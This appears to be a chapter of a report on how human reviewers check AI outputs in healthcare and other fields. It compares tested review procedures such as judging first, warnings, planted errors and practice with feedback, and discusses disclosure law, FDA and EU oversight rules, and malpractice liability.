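California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law requires neither if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. It does not cover messages about appointments, billing or other administrative matters.

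California specifies the reviewer's qualification, which Article 50(4) does not. But a licence is only a rough guide to expertise. A nurse and a heart specialist both hold one, yet they would not notice the same mistakes in a message about a heart drug.

Neither law requires a "reviewed by a human" label. A reader cannot tell whether text without an AI label came from a person, from an AI whose work somebody reviewed, or from an organisation that broke the rules. The ten newsrooms that worked with Trusting News always had a journalist review AI-assisted content before publication. An EU publisher that did the same and took editorial responsibility could leave the AI label off its text.

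Since AI labels tend to lower trust, organisations have a reason to use these exemptions. Readers benefit if this leads to careful reviews, but a quick read may be enough to avoid the label. Separate human oversight duties apply to some high-risk AI systems, but many news articles and patient messages do not involve such a system.

In California, the quality of the review matters most for AI-drafted replies to patients' questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots at working clinics, clinicians nearly always needed to edit such drafts before sending them. Some of those edits were probably stylistic, but a doctor who skims a draft will miss some of the substantive ones, and the patient may get no notice that AI wrote the message. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their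 care, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied. In their follow-up survey, the most popular of five disclosure wordings was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It names a doctor who can be held responsible for the message, but the patient still wouldn't know whether the doctor had checked it against the record.

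## Review procedures that have been tested

A doctor's name on a message shows the patient who is responsible for it, but the review procedure partly determines whether that doctor catches an error. An organisation can make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, attach warnings to doubtful outputs, plant known errors among the real cases, or give reviewers practice. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, but several tests used lay people or tasks without AI, and some measured only over-reliance or only excessive skepticism.

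### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who reach their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and should be less likely to anchor on the AI's. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

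Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first step, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The table pools the three steps, which did not differ measurably, and compares them with showing the suggestion immediately.

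| Choice of ingredient to replace | Suggestion at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, yet people did about as well overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people did worse with a forcing step when the AI was right:

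- Suggestion at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72% correct
- Forcing step: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% correct

These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, but they suggest that more under-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit.

A small experiment with professionals suggests the same. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who judged first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

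Differences this small could easily be due to chance in such a small group. If they are real, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, judging first is worthwhile once the AI is wrong in about 5% of cases.

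The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where it differed from the AI's. They may have anchored on their first answers. The extra step did not measurably slow them down. They took a median of 152 seconds per image, compared with 139 without it.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a newer, more discouraging trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and in the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

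Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. One possible reason is that they took the AI's agreement as a sign they were right. In that block, the AI could agree with a physician's first answer only when that answer was also wrong, so its agreement would have made them more confident in their mistakes.

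With 48 physicians, the 13-point gap may be partly chance. The AI also failed more abruptly than most working systems do, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But the trial is evidence against relying on judging first as a safeguard, especially when reviewers are unsure of their own answers. Neely's figures combine the AI's right and wrong answers in the earlier blocks, so they do not show whether judging first made physicians reject more of the right answers.

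Judging first is still useful for measurement, since it records the unaided answer that the answer-twice method needs.

### Warnings on doubtful outputs

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of warning together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The first kind applies equally to every output, so it can only make reviewers more cautious in general. The second appears mainly on wrong outputs, so it can also help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones.

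Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial explains that three language models would rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

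- red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests
- orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines all six cases, so the gain could have come from better discrimination or from general caution.

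Caution alone could produce a gain of this size because half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the warnings made physicians more suspicious of everything, which raised their scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 5 points on cases with right advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, as might be the case with a good tool, the same change would lower the average score:

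0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.75 points

The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could not have helped physicians pick out the wrong recommendations. The traffic light could have helped, but everyone who saw one warning also saw the other. A trial with four groups (neither warning, each one alone, and both) could distinguish their effects if it scored right and wrong recommendations separately.

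*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which warnings were equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers. The 404 participants, all US adults, answered yes-or-no medical questions, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, half had an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but". The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated here from the two acceptance rates.

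| Answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, people accepted fewer hedged answers, whether correct or incorrect, and did not become better at telling the two apart. The impersonal hedge raised the share of correct answers that people rejected by almost 12 percentage points.

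The comparison between groups is more favourable. People who never saw a hedge accepted 67% of wrong answers and 88.5% of right ones. The first-person group did better on both, even when the answer had no hedge, though the comparison is rough because the acceptance rates come from separate statistical models. Seeing occasional hedges may have made this group more careful throughout. They could use other sources, and reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, which could be a problem where staff already use a good tool too little.

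A warning works much better when it is accurate and easy to act on. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 120 people use an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. For some, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the language model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. Some also saw the more probable measurements highlighted in green.

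On the task where the tool tended to give a wrong figure, 26% of people who saw no highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. All groups were highly accurate on the two easy tasks. The highlights led people to check when the answer was more likely to be wrong. Among those who had asked the tool for a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 searched again on the second task, where the answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 did on the third, where it was often unreliable.

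This is evidence of better discrimination, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the hard task, so the red highlights tended to mark real errors and a second search usually gave the right figure. A doctor who sees a red light may have no quick way to find the right answer.

A warning system can also miss errors, and reviewers may check less carefully when they see no warning. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong and a reviewer without warnings catches five of them. With warnings, the same reviewer catches 90% of the flagged errors and 10% of the unflagged ones. If the system flags seven of the ten errors, the reviewer catches 6.6 on average. If it flags only four, the reviewer catches 4.2, fewer than without warnings.

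Using several models to set the warning, as in the traffic-light trial, helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. One of the three raters in that trial was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendations. Models may also notice an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three raters shared a mistake, a recommendation containing it could get a green light, and reviewers would then have less reason to look for the mistake.

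### Setting out two analyses side by side

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a customised GPT-4 compared its analysis with the physician's in a table of possible diagnoses. The table showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, and listed the evidence for and against it. Such a table can direct a physician's attention to the disagreements. It also includes evidence against the AI's suggestions, which an ordinary recommendation may leave out.

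As described earlier, physicians scored higher with this system than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's analysis before or after answering. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12. They had already earned full marks in 61 cases, so they improved in about 61% of the 85 cases where they could. In the rest of those 85, they may have rejected good advice, or the AI's advice may have been no better than their own answers.

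The trial's closest measure of over-reliance is the 12 falls, about 8% of cases. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored well on its own, so physicians seldom had to resist badly wrong advice. Such advice could be harder to resist when it comes with a persuasive written argument. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people followed wrong suggestions more often when they also saw the AI's written reasoning.

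The trial also can't show that the comparison helped, because every group that used the customised AI had access to the comparison. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first could choose whether to open the comparison, and they scored at least as well as those who were shown it automatically. Most of the gain may have come from making sure that physicians read a good analysis. NASA researchers who tried a claim-by-claim display also had more to compare, but they did not edit the AI's drafts measurably more.

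Comparing a physician's analysis with the AI's is useful only if the two are independent, but the AI did not always follow the instruction to analyse the case on its own first. In 48% of a sample of cases where physicians answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% of cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answers. A table that marks a diagnosis as proposed by "both" therefore overstates how much support it has. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case, storing its analysis, and only then adding the physician's answers.

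The model also left out the comparison in 10% of the cases where physicians answered first. Cases took 688 seconds on average when physicians answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions increased the gap to 92 seconds, which was significant.

### Planting known errors

When an AI is nearly always right, reviewers get little practice at finding errors and have little reason to expect them. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, because they rarely see a real weapon. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual remedy, in which software inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and gives feedback. At many airports,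 EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Planted targets may also improve detection directly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on them. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not increase and stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students had become better at telling displays with a T from displays without one. They searched for about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 before deciding that no T was present, and the extra displays increased the number they had to search by a fifth.

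In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Later experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. If people who review AI outputs respond the same way, planting wrong doses would help them find other wrong doses but might do little to help them notice missing diagnoses.

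Planted errors must also look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 airport screeners reviewed 600 of the altered X-rays and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Realistic test errors for AI summaries would come from mistakes the system has actually made, inserted into cases where someone has confirmed the right answer.

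Neely recommends that companies plant errors to find out whether human review works, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same for people who review AI agents' work. That paper notes that nobody has publicly shared such a test of human reviewers at frontier AI companies. Laboratory studies often plant wrong advice to measure over-reliance during an experiment, but they don't show whether regularly planting errors keeps professionals alert over months of ordinary work.

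A test of reviewers would need outputs known to be correct as well as planted errors. Someone who rejects everything catches every planted error, so a score based on errors alone rewards under-reliance. The test would also need many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. A hospital could learn something about a whole department reasonably quickly, but would need much longer to judge one doctor fairly. The hospital would also have to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it.

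### Practice and feedback

The physicians in Qazi's earlier trial had taken a course on the weaknesses of AI and still followed planted errors. Practice on difficult cases may work better. Joseph's *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem* describes a *JAMA* trial in which 800 emergency physicians had to decide which injured older patients to send to a trauma centre. The task is difficult partly because severely injured older patients are rare, and the median physician saw only two a year.

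The researchers assigned some of the physicians to play a video game that presented many such cases and gave immediate feedback, for two hours at first and then for 20 minutes every quarter. The physicians who played failed to transfer 49% of severely injured older patients, compared with 57% for those who received the usual education. They did not send more patients to trauma centres unnecessarily, so the game seems to have made them better at recognising who needed a transfer, not just more cautious. The effect was strongest in the first 30 days after playing and then faded. A combined measure of deaths and readmissions within 30 days did not improve, but the trial was too small to be conclusive on that measure.

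Serious errors are rare when an AI is good, and reviewers may not learn about the ones they miss. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. That would give them practice at spotting errors, but the sessions should also include plenty of correct advice. Someone who trains on cases where the AI is usually wrong may be just as suspicious of it on a ward where it is usually right.

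As with the alarms described earlier, feedback in ordinary work is lopsided. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, points out that a cashier who accepts a fake ID may never find out, while a customer whose genuine ID is rejected can complain and show other proof. A doctor who accepts a wrong AI suggestion may also never learn of the mistake, and over time this missing feedback could lead reviewers to accept too much.

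An organisation can correct the imbalance by having someone check a random sample of accepted outputs and tell the reviewers what they missed. If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, checking 50 a month would find one error a month on average, provided the checker catches every error. That may be too few for one reviewer to learn from, so sharing the cases across a team makes sense. Feedback on correct outputs also matters, because people in the speed-dating experiment who learned each outcome gave the AI's advice more weight.

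### The procedures compared

The last two rows cover tasks without AI, where missed targets or patients are the closest equivalent to over-reliance, and false alarms to under-reliance.

| Procedure | Evidence | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | 199 lay people, with other forcing steps; 19 veterinary radiologists; 48 physicians | Lower in the first two studies, but no better in the heart-sound trial | Probably slightly higher | No measurable difference for the radiologists |
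| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians | Probably lower, as overall scores rose by 7.6 points | Unclear | Little to read, but each extra check takes time |
| Hedges placed at random | 404 lay people, including a group without AI | Lower | Higher on hedged answers, by 3 to 12 points | About 10 to 25 seconds per hedged answer |
| Highlighting doubtful numbers | 120 lay people | Much lower on the one hard task | No measurable change on easy tasks | Often an extra search |
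| Two analyses side by side | 70 physicians | Not tested with planted errors; scores fell in 8% of cases | Probably lower, as scores rose in 36% of cases | About 1 to 1.5 minutes more per case than when the AI went first |
| Planted errors | 102 students looking for letters | Fewer misses, mainly of targets like the planted ones | No more false alarms | About 8% longer per search that found nothing, plus the planted cases |
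| Practice with feedback | 800 emergency physicians | Missed transfers fell from 57% to 49% | No more unnecessary transfers | Two hours, then 20 minutes a quarter |

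## What law and liability ask of reviewers

A hospital can mostly choose whether its doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's output, see warnings, or practise on planted errors. Existing rules mainly cover what information a reviewer gets and whether the reviewer has real power over the decision. Liability affects how the reviewer uses that power, because a doctor who expects to be sued for disagreeing with an AI has a reason to agree with it.

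### Whether a clinician can check the recommendation

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions can count as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. The developer must also intend the software to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

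FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, recommends giving the professional:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how it works, what data the developers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected

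It would help the anaesthetist most to know what data is missing, for example that the summary used no medication data from after 3 March. The guidance also recommends identifying sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version. It recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first, which seems wise because many of the NASA researchers who tried PaperTrail found it cluttered.

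Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA therefore still oversees a tool that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar tool that predicts longer-term risk. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care.

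The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports this, because a countdown did not make pathologists abandon right answers more often. The exclusion still makes sense, because a clinician with no time to read an explanation cannot use it, and the FDA's oversight of the product can replace some of the checking the clinician can't do.

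The test's main weakness is that it concerns what a clinician could review, and most people with access to sources don't open them. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but a product could probably pass with explanations that few clinicians ever read.

### The end of the US rule on source attributes

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of federally certified health-record software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool in the software, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how it performed in tests and how the developer will monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

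The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, published the change on 28 October. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms the dates. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the change also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep the attributes up to date. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

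ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The original proposal had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

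A hospital committee choosing a sepsis alert needs to know whether the developer tested it on similar patients. It is plausible that clinicians rarely looked at the source attributes, because these describe a model in general and not a particular patient. But how often clinicians opened them cannot show whether this information helped hospitals buy better tools. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an August 2026 essay from The Regulatory Review, also objected that the plan would weaken oversight.

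Nonalgorithmic also slightly overstates the gap when it warns that the rule against discrimination is the only federal minimum left for tools outside the FDA's device review. Many developers who want to avoid device regulation still have to make their tools' recommendations reviewable, and the FDA recommends disclosing much of the same information. However, developers will no longer need to monitor a predictive tool after installation to keep their certification. Hospitals can require both disclosure and monitoring in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand fresh information with every model update.

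### When a human has really taken part

European law is more explicit about the reviewer's role. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

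These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The physicians in Pakistan had learned about the bias in their course, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs, and the override power it guarantees would let an overseer reject all of them.

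The article has one stricter requirement, for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate verification is more promising than checking together, since pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka and Mosier's flight experiments. But if both people see the AI's match first, the same resemblance may mislead them both.

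Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can't escape the article by having an employee approve every output without reading it. Guidance from EU regulators calls for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It also lets organisations make solely automated decisions in more situations, provided they offer safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

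In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

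If reviewers nearly always follow an output, the law may treat the decision as the machine's, even though a person had the final say. This differs from over-reliance as researchers usually measure it. Bank employees who follow accurate scores in 98% of cases may make very few mistakes, and they might make more if they disagreed more often to prove their independence. Beyond accuracy, Article 22 protects the applicant's chance to have a person consider their circumstances and to challenge the result.

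A record of how often reviewers changed the outcome is better evidence of involvement than a signature. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a pilot in which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they approved 58% of the requests it had not approved (22 of every 38).

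Those clinicians clearly had real power over the result. The figures do not show how many of the reversals were right, but there was reason to suspect the denials, because the vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. A much lower reversal rate would have been harder to interpret.

### Lawsuits over disagreeing with an AI

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this caused harm. An AI's output can become evidence about whether the doctor met that standard. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested the effect of such evidence in an *NEJM AI* study, using simulated lawsuits against radiologists. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes the study's two cases. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the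 patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

Mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case when the AI had flagged the condition that the radiologist missed. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim gives no percentages for those cases, so the two figures don't show how much the AI's disagreement mattered. Many jurors would presumably blame a radiologist who missed a fatal cancer even if no AI were involved.

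Jurors had some reason to consider the AI's flag, because a warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But hindsight makes the warning seem more persuasive than it was. A lawsuit follows only when the patient was ill, so jurors never see the false alarms the radiologist rightly dismissed. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A juror who knows that most of a tool's alarms are false can more easily see why a careful doctor might dismiss one.

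An older experiment suggests that agreeing with an AI gives some protection outside radiology too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice before a patient came to harm. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice. When it advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get comparable protection.

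These verdicts came from invented cases. Real trials involve expert witnesses and a jury that deliberates together, and many claims settle before trial. Bettelheim reports that few court decisions address how AI changes a doctor's liability. The experiments measured jurors' decisions, and doctors may not change their behaviour to match. If they do, how they change it will probably depend on what they think a court would punish.

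### How liability moves the balance

Suppose missing a disease harms a patient 20 times as much as a follow-up scan does. A scan is then worthwhile if the chance of disease, given what the AI found, is above 1 in 20, or 5%. Now suppose the doctor weighs the same harms, but expects to lose twice as much for missing a disease that the AI had flagged, and half as much for missing one when the AI had found nothing.

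| What the AI found | Doctor's loss from a missed disease | Doctor orders a scan if the chance of disease is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either result, no effect on liability | 20 | 5% |
| A problem | 40 | 2.5% |
| Nothing | 10 | 10% |

A doctor who puts the chance at 4% after a flag orders a scan that isn't worth its cost. A doctor who puts it at 7% after an all-clear sends the patient home without a worthwhile scan. Both doctors follow the AI too readily, so they will reject fewer right outputs but accept more wrong ones.

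Liability for following an AI would have the opposite effect. If courts were especially harsh on doctors who missed a disease after trusting an all-clear, and the doctor's loss from such a miss rose to 40, the doctor would order a scan whenever the chance of disease was above 2.5%. Many of the patients scanned would be healthy people whom the software had rightly cleared. Doctors would catch more of the software's misses, but they would also under-rely on it more often.

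The balance stays the same only if the expected penalty for a missed disease is the same whatever the AI found. Even an equal penalty can lead to too many scans if the doctor fears a lawsuit but someone else pays for the scan. If the doctor bore only a tenth of the scan's cost, for example, the threshold after a flag would fall from 2.5% to 0.25%. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

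Changing the penalties in this way doesn't help a doctor tell right outputs from wrong ones. Tying protection to the quality of the check could help more. Bettelheim reports that in other research by Bernstein and colleagues, double-checking the AI's results reduced the malpractice risk and improved prospective jurors' views of whether the doctor had met the duty of care. A doctor who can reduce the risk by looking again has a reason to do so, and a second look may reveal whether the doctor or the AI was right. But a doctor could also click through the image twice just to create a record, and in the circuit-board experiment, time spent looking appeared to be weak evidence of attention.

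In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Shielding any doctor who followed the AI would make agreeing with it even safer legally, and so encourage over-reliance. This effect would be weaker if the shield covered only doctors who could show they had genuinely checked the AI's output, though courts would need a workable way to recognise a genuine check.

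### Blame without control

A further objection is that human reviewers can be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the reviewer takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, argue that too much responsibility shifts to the human operator because people think the operator controls how the technology is used. They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it, or regulators. This finding alone doesn't prove the blame is unfair, since a physician sometimes has both the time and the evidence to catch an error.

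Reviewers often lack the time to check properly, as when verifying an AI's citations by hand would take far longer than the consultation. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer 25 minutes for 100 outputs, five of them wrong, and at that speed the reviewer catches one. With three minutes per output the reviewer would catch four, but the review would take five hours. A heavier penalty on the reviewer would not provide that time, and it may lead the reviewer to reject more outputs on suspicion or to resign. The employer could provide the time, so a penalty on the employer is more likely to prevent the errors.

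Courts can take such limits into account, as the Delaware judge seems to have done in sparing the local counsel. But one decision gives other reviewers little reassurance. A nurse approving summaries may have no real option to stop, whereas a lawyer can at least refuse to file a brief.

The opposing argument is that people take more care when they must answer for the result. If nobody is responsible, each person can assume that someone else has checked. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) supports this argument with an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than those with no such duty. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues offer similar evidence, since people accepted fewer wrong answers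 when a right one earned a larger bonus.

In both experiments, participants could find the right answer if they tried. Evidence about the threat of lawsuits in ordinary medicine is less encouraging. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found that most studies showed no link between greater liability risk and better care. Those studies were not about AI, but they are closer to a doctor's situation than the maze experiment is. Lawyers, too, still cite invented cases in court filings despite the threat of personal fines.

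The two arguments are compatible if people are held responsible for what they can control. A doctor who had ten minutes, the current medication list and the authority to change a summary can fairly be blamed for missing a blood thinner on that list. If the hospital allowed 15 seconds and the software hid the date of the record, blaming the doctor would leave the causes of the error in place. The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. In the flight experiment, making students accountable for other aspects of the task, such as their response time, did not reduce automation errors in the same way. A hospital that holds doctors liable for errors but judges them each month on how many summaries they clear may get fast but careless reviews.
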